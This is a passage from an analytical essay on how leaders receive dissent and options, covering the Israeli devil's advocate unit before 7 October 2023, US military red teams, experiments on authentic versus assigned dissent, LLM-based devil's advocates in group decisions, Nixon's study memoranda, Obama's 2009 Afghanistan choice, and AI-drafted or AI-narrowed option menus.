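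Before the attack of 7 October 2023, the head of the Israeli military's Devil's Advocate Unit warned four times that Hamas would soon start a confrontation, according to a Channel 12 report summarised in The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil's Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn*. He sent papers on 21 and 26 September, which he says went to all decision-makers in the military and the political leadership. He made the same case on 26 September at the intelligence branch's annual strategic assessment, and again the next day at a weekly debate before the head of military intelligence. He argued that Hamas would act because Israel was moving towards normal relations with Saudi Arabia and the rival Palestinian Authority was recovering. The prevailing view was that Hamas wanted quiet in Gaza.

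The report relies on a letter the officer wrote on 3 December, after the attack, when he had a strong motive to show that he had done his job. If the letter is accurate, he was right about Hamas's intentions, but the passages Channel 12 quoted give no date, place or method of attack, so a commander could not have known from them to reinforce the border on a particular night. It is also unclear which politicians read the papers. The Jewish Virtual Library quotes the office of Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu denying that he received any warning about war in Gaza before 6:29 on the morning of the attack. The office was responding to a report about a different warning, from the head of the Shin Bet security service, but its denial was broad enough to cover this one.

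Officials also dismissed more specific evidence. The Institute for Defense Analyses quotes a sergeant in Unit 8200, the signals-intelligence unit, who emailed senior intelligence officers in late September or early October that Hamas's attack plan was no longer only on paper. A lieutenant colonel replied to her warnings, "It sounds imaginary to me." Ynet's *There were 5 warning signs the night before the Hamas invasion* reports that officials explained away five signs the night before the attack, and that the head of military intelligence knew of them but did not join that night's assessment. The unit's lack of influence was therefore only part of a wider failure to take contrary evidence seriously.

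Two weeks before the 7 October attack, the commander of Unit 8200 circulated a letter warning that the error of 1973 could recur, according to the National Institute for Public Policy (2024). The institute thinks the later surprise was more complete, because in 1973 Israel's leaders knew, though too late, that war was imminent, while on the morning of 7 October they did not remotely expect what happened.

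In February 2025, the Israeli military published its own review of the events that led to the surprise and the deficiencies in readiness. The Hoover Institution's *Who Should Provide Strategic Warning to Israel* (2025) describes Israel as having only just begun to learn lessons, with how to structure responsibility for warning still open to debate. The military's review confirms that intelligence and preparation failed, but it does not show that a stronger devil's advocate would have prevented the failure.

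The unit had access to decision-makers but no power over the agenda. As far as the published account goes, it could not make a commander schedule a decision, order a search for evidence that would settle the dispute, or explain in writing why he disagreed. The commanders who received its papers also knew that its job was to challenge the consensus, so they could discount the September papers as routine. The defence that works for Johnson is hard to extend to them, because he listened to Ball's proposal before turning it down. A commander who files a paper and carries on as before may never have considered the question.

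### The US Army's red teams

The American military had the same difficulty with its red teams. Gerber (2026), in *Who Stress-Tests U.S. War Plans?*, writes that the army founded the University of Foreign Military and Cultural Studies in 2004 to train red teams, after planning failures in Iraq. Within a decade, many of the combatant commands, the headquarters that run American operations in each region, had adopted similar methods. But the school closed in 2021 without a designated successor, and many commands gave up their permanent red teams while keeping groups that imitate the enemy. Gerber blames shortages of time and money, as well as resistance to being challenged.

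Gerber served on Central Command's red team in 2012 and 2013. The team questioned the command's planning assumptions that Afghan forces could keep the Taliban from power after the international mission ended and that Bashar al-Assad's government in Syria would soon fall. The Taliban took Kabul in 2021, and Assad stayed in power until the end of 2024. Planners acknowledged the team's alternatives at the time, but no rule required them to show these to the decision-makers, and they had no clear process for writing a contingency plan without an order. Gerber advocates red teams and chose two cases in which hers was right. A fair test would also count the sound assumptions that the team questioned.

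Gerber proposes that commanders must hear a red team's findings and that planners must record why they set any of them aside. The US intelligence agencies adopted a similar rule for their own reports in 2015. Staff can satisfy such a rule with stock phrases, and Gerber herself cites research showing that organisations often use red teams for show. The rule would have changed little in July 1965, because Johnson had reasons for rejecting Ball and could easily have written them down. The Israeli officers who received the September papers would have had a harder task, since each would have had to explain why he still believed that Hamas wanted quiet.

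## Experiments on assigned and genuine dissent

George Ball believed what he told Johnson about Vietnam, while the head of Israel's devil's advocate unit was assigned to disagree. Neither man changed his government's decision, and the two cases differ in too many other ways to show whether sincerity makes dissent more useful. In an experiment, researchers can have a believer and a role-player make the same argument, then compare how people respond.

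In Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018), the psychologist Charlan Nemeth traces the devil's advocate to 1587, when the Catholic Church began to have someone argue against each candidate for sainthood. The Church abolished the traditional post in 1983. When it later considered Mother Teresa, it invited the writer Christopher Hitchens, who had called her a fraud, to make the case against her. The Church heard him and judged his argument irrelevant. Nemeth suspects he still made it examine the evidence more carefully, the kind of effect she has looked for in her experiments.

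### Assigned conflict and consensus

Management researchers first asked whether assigned conflict is better than none. They compared devil's advocacy with dialectical inquiry, in which the critics must also offer a rival plan, and with consensus, in which the members talk until they agree. Some studies added an "expert" condition, which *Effects of Planning Aids and Presentation Media on Performance and Affective Responses*, a 1984 study, describes as basing decisions on the analyses and proposals of staff experts. This condition resembles the position of a leader who receives a single recommendation.

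In 1986 Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan had groups work on a strategy problem using devil's advocacy, dialectical inquiry or consensus. The first two methods led to better recommendations and better underlying assumptions than consensus did, and dialectical inquiry brought out better assumptions than devil's advocacy. But members of the consensus groups were more satisfied and more willing to go on working together.

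A group can do well simply because one member is very able, so Schweiger and Sandberg (1989), in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making*, compared groups' work with what their members produced alone. Groups using either conflict method did better than their average member, and mostly better than their best one, while consensus groups did not. On this kind of task, a leader could gain more from an organised argument than from listening only to the best adviser.

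The evidence is less clear on which conflict method is better. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro gave 25 groups a complex planning task. Groups with a devil's advocate produced better assumptions than those using dialectical inquiry, the reverse of the 1986 result, but took longer. The researchers also divided the groups by how complex their members' thinking was. This left only about six groups for each combination of method and complexity, so a few unusual groups could have changed the result.

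Summaries of the field also disagree. Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, write that past research found both techniques better than relying on experts, but the 1984 study had described earlier results as conflicting. Collins, in *Improving deliberation*, cites a 1996 review by Katzenstein for the view that the evidence on devil's advocates is mixed. Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006), in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, cite the same review and a 1990 review by Schwenk as evidence that artificial dissent improves group decisions. They add that these techniques also give a discussion more structure, which might produce some of the benefit.

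Assigned conflict probably helps a group that would otherwise have none, but these studies don't compare it with real disagreement. A leader choosing between a devil's advocate and an adviser who sincerely objects needs that comparison.

### The same words from a believer and a role-player

Nemeth began the first of two experiments on this question in 1998, with three graduate students at Berkeley. Participants sat in groups of four around a table, separated by partitions, and communicated only by computer. They had to agree on compensation for pain and suffering in a personal injury case, choosing from eight bands from "$1 to $75,000" to "over $525,000". Nemeth knew from pretests that people would choose a low figure, and every participant chose one below $150,000.

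Each participant learned that two of the three others agreed with her. In one condition, the third agreed too. In another, the third sincerely favoured high compensation. In the last, the third argued for high compensation because the experimenter had asked her to play devil's advocate. The messages actually came from a program, so the sincere dissenter and the devil's advocate used identical arguments.

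Afterwards the participants listed their thoughts about the case. The researchers coded whether each thought was the participant's own or only paraphrased the material or others' comments, and whether the thoughts favoured the participant's original position or considered both sides. People who had faced a sincere dissenter had the most thoughts of their own and considered both sides, while those who had faced a devil's advocate had more thoughts supporting their original position.

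In the second experiment, reported in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) tried to make the role-player as convincing as possible. They compared a sincere dissenter with three devil's advocates. Participants did not know what the first advocate really thought. They knew that the second disagreed with the case she was making and the third agreed with it. Each group discussed a management problem for eight rounds while an accomplice typed the dissenter's comments from the same script. Participants then suggested as many solutions as they could.

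The sincere dissenter led people to produce more and better solutions than any of the devil's advocates did. What participants knew about an advocate's own opinion made no difference. The comparison with the third advocate is the most surprising, because she and the sincere dissenter made the same case in the same words, and participants knew that both believed it. The only difference was that the experimenter had asked her to argue it. If this holds in government, making Ball's dissent official may have weakened it even among colleagues who knew he meant it.

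Nemeth argues that people respond to a role-player by reinforcing their own view, which psychologists call bolstering. They have no prospect of changing the role-player's mind and no sign that she believes what she is saying, so they treat her objections as something to answer. When someone sincerely disagrees and keeps saying so in front of a majority, its members begin to ask whether she might be right, and they review the evidence much as they did when they first formed an opinion. Nemeth thinks this helps even if the dissenter is wrong.

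The lists of thoughts from the first experiment are good evidence of bolstering, but the rest of the explanation is Nemeth's interpretation. Unlike a president's advisers, her participants read scripted messages and could not question the dissenter freely. Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues point out that seeing a different opinion may not have the same effect as discussing it in a group, and that more creative solutions are not necessarily better.

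### Biased searches and losing investments

Two later experiments varied real and assigned dissent separately, so that some groups had both. Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002) recruited 201 employees and managers. Some groups agreed at the outset about which option was best and others did not, and some groups of each kind used a devil's advocate. The researchers measured how much each group sought information that supported the option it already favoured. Real disagreement did more to prevent this bias than a devil's advocate did.

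Confidence explained an important part of the result. Presumably people who learned that a colleague disagreed became less sure of themselves and so more willing to look at unwelcome evidence. This matters to a leader because he usually sees only the evidence his advisers have collected. If they all wanted the same option from the start, that evidence may make the option look stronger than it is, and he cannot tell this by reading it.

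Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009), in *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, studied why groups persist with a failing course of action or put more into it. Each participant first decided alone how to divide money between two alternatives. The researchers then formed groups of three whose members had either similar or different preferences, and gave some groups a devil's advocate. Over a series of decisions, escalation fell in the groups that had both different preferences and a devil's advocate.

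The role-player appears more useful in this result than in Nemeth's experiments. A formal duty to object may help keep a real disagreement going after the members would have preferred to settle it. It is less clear that the groups made better decisions, because putting more money into a failing project is sometimes sensible, and Greitemeyer and colleagues discuss whether the behaviour was rational.

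### When each adviser knows something different

Real disagreement does not always help. Some of the best evidence comes from hidden profiles, problems in which each member of a group knows facts that the others don't. The facts they all know make a poor option look best, and they can identify the right one only by combining all their information. A president faces a similar problem when diplomats, generals and intelligence officers each have only part of the relevant information.

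Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced the method in 1985. When every member had all the information, 83 per cent of groups chose the best option, but only 18 per cent did when the facts were scattered among the members. Only 12 per cent of groups that began with a disagreement found the best option, against 24 per cent of groups that began in agreement, although Stasser and Titus had expected initial disagreement to help.

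A 2002 experiment by Brodbeck and colleagues was more encouraging. Half of the groups whose three members all preferred different options solved the problem, compared with 5 per cent of groups with a single dissenter and none of the groups that began in agreement. However, there were only three options, so one member of each fully divided group must have preferred the right answer from the start, and that member's presence might explain the higher success rate.

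Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues removed this difficulty in 2006 by giving 135 groups of three a choice of four job candidates. One candidate was the best and the other three looked equally attractive, so all three members could disagree without any of them being right. Groups that began in agreement on a poor candidate hardly ever found the best one. Groups that began in disagreement found the best one significantly more often, even when every member had started with a wrong candidate, and more often still when someone had favoured the right one. One dissenter helped as much as a three-way split. Disagreement helped mainly because it made groups discuss the candidates more intensively, though it also made their discussions somewhat less biased.

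This is the strongest evidence that disagreement itself can lead to better decisions. It comes from groups whose members talked to one another and worked on a problem with a right answer. It also fits Nemeth's claim that a dissenter can help even when wrong.

Klocke (2007) found that members of hidden-profile groups who began with different preferences were more biased in what they told one another, putting forward facts that suited their own choice. But they were less biased in how they evaluated information, and they made better decisions as long as the group had not received any special training. Klocke tried two kinds of training, and both got groups to discuss more information and reduced the bias towards their own preferences, but neither improved their decisions. The quality of a decision was related to how individual members processed information and not to what happened at the level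 of the group.

A leader who listens to rival advisers should therefore expect each to select the facts that suit their own case. The benefit depends on somebody weighing the facts with an open mind, and it may disappear if the leader leaves the weighing to the rivals. Most of these experiments had the members decide together, so they do not test George's conjecture that a leader who decides alone after hearing the argument can get the benefits of conflict without the deadlock.

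### Language models as devil's advocates

A human devil's advocate risks annoying colleagues, and a junior one risks his career. An AI system has neither problem, which makes it attractive for the role. In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested an AI devil's advocate in groups whose members had unequal power.

The researchers, at the South Korean university UNIST, put 48 people into 12 groups of four, each with three "seniors" and one "junior". Participants believed that each senior would earn 20,000 won, while the junior would earn 15,000 plus another 5,000 only if the seniors thought he deserved it. Everyone actually received 20,000. The groups chatted online about which employee to promote and which contractor to hire. The seniors' instructions favoured a safe, proven choice, while the junior's favoured a bold one.

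Each group did one task without AI and the other with a system built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The system summarised the emerging opinion and politely questioned it after about every eight messages. On a seven-point scale, the juniors' satisfaction with the process rose from 3.92 to 4.68 and their satisfaction with the outcome from 4.08 to 4.96. Seniors also became more satisfied. Neither juniors nor seniors felt significantly safer about speaking up, and the small rise in mental workload was not significant either. The researchers did not measure whether the decisions were better.

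*Amplifying Minority Voices* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes the team's plan for helping the junior more directly. He could send the AI a private message, which it would rewrite and post as its own opinion to protect him from the seniors' displeasure. The team expected this to make juniors feel safer.

*Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) then tested the relay with 96 people in 24 groups. Each group did one task without AI and one with it. In the AI task, half the groups received the AI's own counterarguments, and the other half received counterarguments mixed with the junior's relayed messages. The seniors did not know about the relay. The table below shows the juniors' average results, with the first three rows on a seven-point scale.

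| | No AI | Counterarguments | Relay and counterarguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt safe to speak up | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Felt marginalised | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Satisfaction with the process | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |
| Characters typed | 578 | 535 | 709 |

The relay made juniors feel less safe and more marginalised, the opposite of what its designers had hoped. The interviews suggest that this was because seniors gave little weight to the AI's messages. One senior said, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." This did not hurt the junior when the AI had produced the counterargument itself. But when seniors ignored a relayed message, the junior knew that they were dismissing his own argument, and he could not defend it without revealing that it was his.

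Juniors also reported greater mental demand and time pressure with the relay, and complained about having to wait eight turns for the AI to speak. The evidence that the relay increased their participation is weak. They typed about a fifth more than they did without AI, but the difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and they did not send more messages.

The counterargument results in the 2026 study probably come from the same 12 groups as the 2025 results, rather than from a replication. The juniors' safety scores match to two decimal places, and averaging the 2026 study's two measures of outcome quality gives the 2025 figure. If the groups are the same, juniors in them felt slightly safer with the AI than without it (4.08 against 3.67), while juniors' scores in the relay groups fell from about 4.83 to 3.17. Either way, each AI condition had only 12 juniors,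 and all the participants were Korean.

Neither system did much to increase the junior's influence. In the 2026 study, the final decision followed the seniors' preference about 80 per cent of the time, and juniors did not report significantly more influence with the counterarguments than without AI. The higher satisfaction may therefore be a bad sign, because an AI that objects every eight messages could, with almost no effort, give a group the sense of a fair hearing that Thomson saw among Johnson's advisers. One junior said that if the outcome was going to be the same, it was better to decide without the AI.

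Lee and colleagues suggest making the objections harder to ignore, for example by requiring a short reply from every member before a vote. This resembles Gerber's proposal for red teams and has the same weakness: people can reply without thinking. A stronger model than GPT-4o might also raise points that senior members could not easily dismiss.

### Could an AI be an authentic dissenter?

Authentic dissent comes from someone who holds the dissenting view, so an AI told to object is a devil's advocate. Nemeth's second experiment suggests that people will treat it as one however good its arguments are, since even a dissenter known to believe her position lost her effect once the experimenter had assigned her the role. Similarly, the Korean seniors said that the AI was less credible because its position shifted with the group's consensus. A system designed to question whatever the majority favours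 will object to the junior's option as soon as the others accept it.

But a leader does not have to tell an AI to object. He could give it the plan and the evidence and ask whether the plan will work, without hinting at the answer he wants. Its objection would then be worth as much as an objection from a human adviser with the same record of objecting to bad plans and accepting good ones, whether or not an AI can believe anything.

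Researchers could measure that record without a group by giving the system sound and flawed versions of the same plans, asking a neutral question, and counting how often it objected to each. Then they would answer its objections with good and bad rebuttals. A system is of little use as a dissenter if it gives way to any confident reply or never gives way at all.

They would need a separate experiment to find out whether people respond to such a system as they do to a sincere person. Lee and colleagues propose comparing the same kind of message with a human label and an AI label, because several of their participants said they might have paid more attention to a person. A fuller test could use one objection, word for word, and tell different groups that it came from:

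- a person who believes it,
- a person assigned to argue it,
- an AI told to object, or
- an AI that reached it after a neutral question.

Other groups would hear no objection. Every group would work on a hidden profile, which has a right answer, and one member would make the final decision. The objection would be sound in half the groups that heard it and mistaken in the rest. Researchers would record what the decision-maker thought about, what further information he asked for and whether he chose correctly.

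If the AI asked a neutral question had the same effect as the sincere person, and the AI told to object did not, leaders could get much of the benefit of authentic dissent by changing how they ask. If people discounted both AIs equally, the problem would be the AI label, and a better question would not solve it. If the AI asked the neutral question persuaded people as often when it was wrong as when it was right, it would have a sincere dissenter's influence without helping the leader judge its advice better.

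Even a convincing AI might not replace the work of thinking through the opposite case. In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth describes an exercise in which someone spends several days writing out why a decision is wrong and then answers questions about it. She considers this about as close to authentic dissent as people can get without a real dissenter, because it changes how the writer thinks. An AI could write the same pages in a minute, but a leader who only read them would skip the thinking that Nemeth believes makes the exercise useful.

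## Required option lists, from Nixon's White House to AI systems

When George Ball argued against the war in July 1965, Lyndon Johnson complained that he had pointed out the danger without proposing an alternative. A dissenter can convince a leader that a plan is bad, but if the staff have worked out only one plan, the leader must still choose between that plan and nothing. One answer is to require officials to present several options. Richard Nixon made this a rule when he became president in January 1969, and American environmental law has required something similar since 1970. More recently, researchers have proposed that AI systems draw up the list of options or shorten it.

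Eisenhower set the options for Project Solarium himself. Requiring the staff to supply the options saves the president that work, but then someone else decides which ones go on the list.

### Nixon's study memoranda

In *Memorandum on a New NSC System*, Kissinger (1968) gave President-elect Nixon a plan for reorganising the National Security Council. He found fault with both systems Nixon might have copied. Johnson had made his main decisions at a Tuesday lunch with no formal agenda or follow-up, so nobody could be sure that the group had considered every alternative, or even what it had decided. Eisenhower's Council had worked from thorough papers but took up too much of its members' time.

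Kissinger wanted the president to see all the realistic alternatives, the benefits and drawbacks of each, and the views of every interested agency. He warned against the common practice of "setting up extreme alternatives as straw men" to promote the one course officials wanted.

Under the new system, a National Security Study Memorandum assigned the departments a question to study. A group chaired by an assistant secretary of state usually wrote up the choices, with arguments for and against each. A Review Group of senior officials, chaired by Kissinger, checked that the paper was complete and fair before it went to Nixon and the Council. In *NSSM 020*, for example, Kissinger gave a committee under the director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency until 24 February 1969 to set out alternative American positions. The committee could also submit an agreed recommendation, so officials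 who had to list options could still settle on a favourite.

In *Report to the Congress on U.S. Foreign Policy by President Nixon*, published in February 1970, Nixon wrote, "I refuse to be confronted with a bureaucratic consensus." He objected that such a consensus let him only accept or reject it, with no way of knowing the alternatives. He said that the president's job was more than ratifying agreements among departments.

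### Who framed the options

The system took power from the departments and gave much of it to Kissinger. He chaired the group that decided whether a list was complete and drew up the Council's agenda in consultation with the secretary of state. His staff was responsible for defining the options sharply. His plan also let him and Nixon get preliminary studies of controversial subjects without alerting the departments, before Nixon had decided which options to explore seriously.

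According to the Office of the Historian, Nixon and Kissinger designed the system to concentrate decisions with the president. The Nixon Foundation's *President Nixon's Transformation of the National Security Council* adds that Kissinger's control of agendas and information gave him a significant share of policy-making. Both accounts can be right, since Nixon could gain control over his departments while becoming more dependent on his staff.

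Documents published with Kissinger's memorandum show how much the chairmanship mattered. In 1970 a State Department task force found the new machinery useful on balance, but several officials told it that the study memoranda often posed the issues poorly. The task force wanted to strengthen a committee that the under secretary of state chaired. A member of Kissinger's staff warned him that this would diminish the groups he chaired, and urged him to move quickly on a more senior Review Group, which Kissinger had already been considering. Nixon created it six days later, with Kissinger as chairman. The group could send a paper to the Council, send it straight to Nixon, or return it for revision.

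The Council's members also had little time to examine the lists. Laird (1969), in *Memorandum From Secretary of Defense Laird*, complained that papers arrived too late for members to review them properly. Kissinger's staff accepted the complaint but found that the longest delays came from the departments' own groups. A member who receives three options the night before a meeting can compare them but is unlikely to think of a fourth.

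According to American Foreign Relations' *National Security Council*, agency staff suspected that the studies were busywork, meant to occupy them while Nixon and Kissinger made policy. Formal Council meetings fell from 37 in 1969 to 21 in 1970, and to ten in the first two-thirds of 1971. "They had us tied up here for months and months," a State Department official said in The Harvard Crimson's *Kissinger in the White House*. These officials had lost influence and may have seen a deliberate tactic in what was only a clumsy system. But George thought that options needed advocates, and with fewer meetings, Nixon had fewer chances to hear the departments defend theirs.

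Kissinger later joked that departments could easily get round a rule like his. In the extract from his memoirs in Time's *Crisis and Confrontation*, he writes that a department forced to present options will typically put its favourite between two absurd ones. He adds that "a totally ignorant decision maker" could satisfy his departments by picking Option Two every time.

### What one adviser can get from a leader

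In 1978, the political economists Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal set out the logic of agenda power in a model where one side makes a proposal and the other can only accept it or keep the status quo. Suppose a leader is deciding how many troops to send. The leader ideally wants to send 30,000, an adviser ideally wants 60,000, and the status quo is zero. The leader judges any number by its distance from 30,000.

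If the adviser offers only 60 or nothing, both options are 30 away from the leader's ideal of 30. The leader is no worse off accepting, so the adviser can get the 60 he wants. (If the leader would refuse when indifferent, the adviser can offer 59.) The leader understands both options but still ends up with twice what he wanted.

The adviser has more power when the status quo is worse for the leader. If the leader's ideal is 30 and the status quo, q, is lower, he will accept any number up to 60 − q, which is as far above his ideal as q is below it.

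| Status quo | Highest number the leader accepts | Leader's distance from his ideal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 30 |
| 10 | 50 | 20 |
| 20 | 40 | 10 |
| 30 | 30 | 0 |

A duty to present three options does not help if the adviser can choose all three. If the leader's ideal is 30, the adviser can offer 60, 80 and 100, and the leader will still pick 60. A serious option between 0 and 60 would help. If the list also includes 45, the leader will pick that and end up 15 away from his ideal instead of 30. A rival adviser might supply such an option, depending on his own aims. If the leader can write in his own number, he can get exactly 30.

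The right to amend is only useful if the leader knows enough to use it. An adviser can say that any force smaller than 60 would fail, and a leader who cannot check this will not dare to amend the proposal to 30. The adviser may also describe the status quo. If he convinces the leader that doing nothing would be as bad as a force 50 away from the leader's ideal, the leader will accept anything up to 80 and consider 60 a good result.

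### Decoys

In this model, the leader's preferences stay the same whatever else is on the list, but real people's choices can shift when someone adds an option nobody wants. Suppose one plan costs $10 billion and takes five years, and another costs $20 billion and takes two. A third plan that costs $20 billion and takes three years is clearly worse than the second, because it costs the same and takes longer, but not clearly worse than the first, because it is faster. Psychologists call the third plan a decoy, because adding it can make people more likely to choose the second.

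Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto reported this effect in 1982. They asked students to choose among products such as cars, restaurants and beers. Adding a decoy raised the share choosing the option it was meant to favour by about nine percentage points on average. This contradicts a basic assumption of many theories of choice, that a new option can only take support away from the existing ones.

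Later attempts to repeat the finding had mixed results. In 2014 Shane Frederick, Leonard Lee and Ernest Baskin found that the effect appeared mainly when people compared options by numbers, and mostly vanished when they saw pictures or tried the products. That same year, Sybil Yang and Michael Lynn got a reliable effect in only 11 of 91 attempts. Huber and his colleagues replied that decoys work only when people don't already have a strong preference and notice that the decoy is the worse option.

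Briefing papers often resemble the conditions where the effect appears, because they describe plans in columns of costs and dates. A leader who already knows what he wants should be fairly safe from it. But an effect of at most nine points suggests that an adviser gains much more from leaving out good options than from adding bad ones.

### Obama and Afghanistan, 2009

In the autumn of 2009 Barack Obama had to decide how many troops to add to the 68,000 the United States already had in Afghanistan. General Stanley McChrystal, the commander there, wanted 40,000 more. According to Bob Woodward's *Obama's Wars*, Admiral Mike Mullen, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, presented four options at a meeting on 11 November.

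| Option | Extra troops | Position of the military leaders |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85,000 | Mullen said so many troops were not available |
| 2 | 40,000 | They preferred this one |
| 2A | 30,000–35,000 | Gates had proposed it; Obama could add a further brigade in December 2010 |
| Hybrid | 20,000 | They said it could not achieve the mission |

Vice President Joe Biden had asked for the hybrid option, and Mullen's deputy, General James Cartwright, had developed it. It was on the list only because Obama had insisted. General David Petraeus, who oversaw the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, cited a war game as proof that the hybrid would fail, and Obama said he would accept that. According to Woodward, the war game had been mostly discussion, and the two people who might have explained this were not at the meeting. Biden later told Obama that nobody could draw that conclusion from it. Obama told Woodward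 that his decisions had not rested on any particular war game, but at the meeting he could not check a claim that removed one of his four options.

"You have essentially given me one option," Obama said, because nobody could supply 85,000 troops, his advisers had ruled out 20,000, and option 2A was the same plan as option 2 with one brigade left for later. Mullen first answered that he had presented a range, then conceded the point. Robert Gates, the defence secretary, agreed that they owed the president another option, but Woodward writes that it never came and that Obama had to help design one himself.

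A chart showed the force rising to 108,000 over 15 months and taking six years to return to 68,000. Obama first asked why the build-up would take so much longer than the one in Iraq, which Petraeus said had taken six months. Petraeus then said he could get all the troops in by the middle of 2010.

At a later meeting, Obama asked what his advisers would do if Congress refused to pay for the 40,000 troops. McChrystal said he would pull back to the main population centres, train Afghan forces and keep attacking the enemy's sanctuaries. Cartwright pointed out that this was essentially the hybrid. Petraeus warned it would mean losing slowly, but several of Obama's aides thought it sounded plausible. Obama's question had led McChrystal to describe a course that the military had told the president was not viable.

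On 25 November Obama told Gates that he would send 30,000 troops. Gates asked for 4,500 support troops already waiting for approval, plus a reserve of 10 per cent. Obama calculated that this would bring the total to 37,500 and refused, though he allowed the reserve for exceptional circumstances. Two days later he spent most of a day dictating six pages of orders while the Pentagon tried to broaden the mission. He limited the mission to what his goals required, ruled out a full counterinsurgency campaign, and ordered a withdrawal to begin in July 2011.

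### Was amending the list the act of choice?

The 30,000 was less of an amendment than it looks, because it was the bottom of the range Gates had proposed. Common Dreams (2009) argues that Gates and his allies biased the choice by defining the options around a middle figure of about 30,000, which they already supported. If so, Obama's decision resembled Kissinger's Option Two. The argument goes a little too far, because by Woodward's account Gates ended up wanting 35,000 and asked for more when he heard the number. But Brookings' *An Obama Story Bob Woodward Doesn't Tell* notes that Obama approved most of McChrystal's request.

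Obama changed the plan more on timing and purpose. He said that the military's chart had marked July 2011 as the point when Afghans could take the lead in some areas. He made that forecast date the start of the withdrawal, though Gates would have preferred the end of the year. The Nation's *Exit* reports that in deference to Gates, Obama let the pace of withdrawal after that date depend on conditions. This left him and his commanders room to argue about how fast it would go.

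Obama risked losing senior members of his team if he refused every option on the list. He talked more than once of sending only 10,000 trainers, and said that this would be easier for him politically. One aide warned that Gates might resign, and a colonel on the NSC staff said that defying the commanders would probably mean replacing McChrystal. Colin Powell, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told Obama that he did not have to put up with this, because unanimous advice could still be wrong and there were other generals. Cartwright concluded that Obama had settled on 30,000 troops to keep his team together. If so, Obama accepted that number partly to get the timetable he wanted.

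An amendment is good evidence of real authority when it changes something the adviser cares about and the adviser resists. Obama's date, his cap on numbers and his narrower mission all meet that test. Accepting a figure from the bottom of the list is weaker evidence, because an adviser who expects a president to choose the lowest number can set it accordingly. Obama probably decided how long the troops would fight and for what purpose, while his advisers had more influence over how many would go. Woodward relied heavily on interviews with Obama and other participants, who had reason to show the president standing up to the military. Even so, he reports that two of Obama's aides complained on 28 November that the military was still outmaneuvering the president.

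### A legal duty to consider alternatives

Nixon could ignore his own rule, but the National Environmental Policy Act, which he signed on 1 January 1970, legally required federal agencies to consider alternatives. Before an agency takes a major action that would significantly affect the environment, it must publish a statement describing the effects and the alternatives. Opponents can sue if the statement is inadequate. But the Supreme Court held in 1989 that the act prescribes only a process, so an agency that has studied a less harmful option may still reject it.

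An agency can often control the alternatives by how it defines its purpose. In *Simmons v. US Army Corps of Engineers* (1997), the city of Marion, Illinois, wanted to dam a creek to supply water to itself and a neighbouring water district. The Corps considered only single sources that could supply both. A federal appeals court ruled that it should also have considered supplying them separately, and warned that an agency could define its purpose so narrowly that no reasonable alternatives remained. Courts can therefore catch this kind of manipulation, but one case does not show how often agencies succeed at it.

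Congress amended the act in 2023. Agencies must now consider a "reasonable range" of alternatives that are technically and economically feasible and meet the purpose of the proposal, and their analysis of taking no action must include any environmental harm that would result. In 2025 the White House's Council on Environmental Quality withdrew the government-wide regulations on how to apply the act. The 1978 version of those regulations had described the alternatives section as the heart of the environmental statement. The Supreme Court ruled the same year, in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, that judges must give agencies substantial deference over what their statements cover. Agencies must still list alternatives after these changes, but they have more freedom to decide which ones count as reasonable.

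A president could not easily rely on lawsuits to check the options in a secret troop plan, but the environmental law suggests that someone outside the drafting office should be able to challenge how the problem is defined as well as the quality of the list.

### Menus drafted by AI

CSIS's *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into the Next National Security Council*, written for the incoming Trump administration, proposes having language models do part of the drafting. Benjamin Jensen and Jose Macias suggest adapting a model to the NSC's records of earlier debates and decisions, and combining it with new intelligence. The model would summarise past arguments and draft questions that policy teams could put to departments. Combined with data from each agency, it would also generate "a menu of policy options", which teams could then test in simulated scenarios. Jensen and Macias say the model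 would speed up the experts' work without replacing them.

The proposal could weaken the departments' control over the list, as Nixon's system did. A model can produce 20 options as easily as three, and it has no budget to protect. But an adviser who wants 60 can be just as sure of getting it with 20 options as with three, if none of them lies between 0 and 60. A model adapted to past debates may also tend to repeat the options that earlier officials thought worth discussing. If it ranks or groups the options before anyone sees them, it will do much of what Kissinger's Review Group did, but without a chairman whom officials can ask why a paper was sent back.

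Another approach lets the person choose which options to consider. In 2023 the computer scientist Tim Miller proposed "evaluative AI", which would give the evidence for and against each of those options without having to recommend one. He argued that when a system recommends one answer, people accept or reject it without thinking much about the reasons. In experiments that Thao Le, Miller and their colleagues published in 2024, people who saw evidence for and against made more accurate decisions than people who were given recommendations. They also relied on the system less, though they ignored it slightly more often when it was right.

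This suits a leader who can already name the serious options. He keeps control of the list, but the system still determines what counts as evidence and how strong it is, so it influences how each option appears to him. It also cannot help much with options he and his staff have missed, unless someone asks it to suggest some.

### When AI narrows the choice

Some researchers have instead shortened the list of options. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025), 1,600 people each played ten games in which they fought a wildfire on a map of 100 tiles. At each step, the player chose one burning tile to put out, and then the fire spread at random to some neighbouring tiles.

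An AI system scored every burning tile by how useful putting out the fire there would be. Players could select only tiles whose scores were within a set distance of the best score, and the other tiles appeared faded. When the distance was 0, players could usually select only the AI's first choice, and when it was 1, they could select any burning tile. The researchers tried many distances in between.

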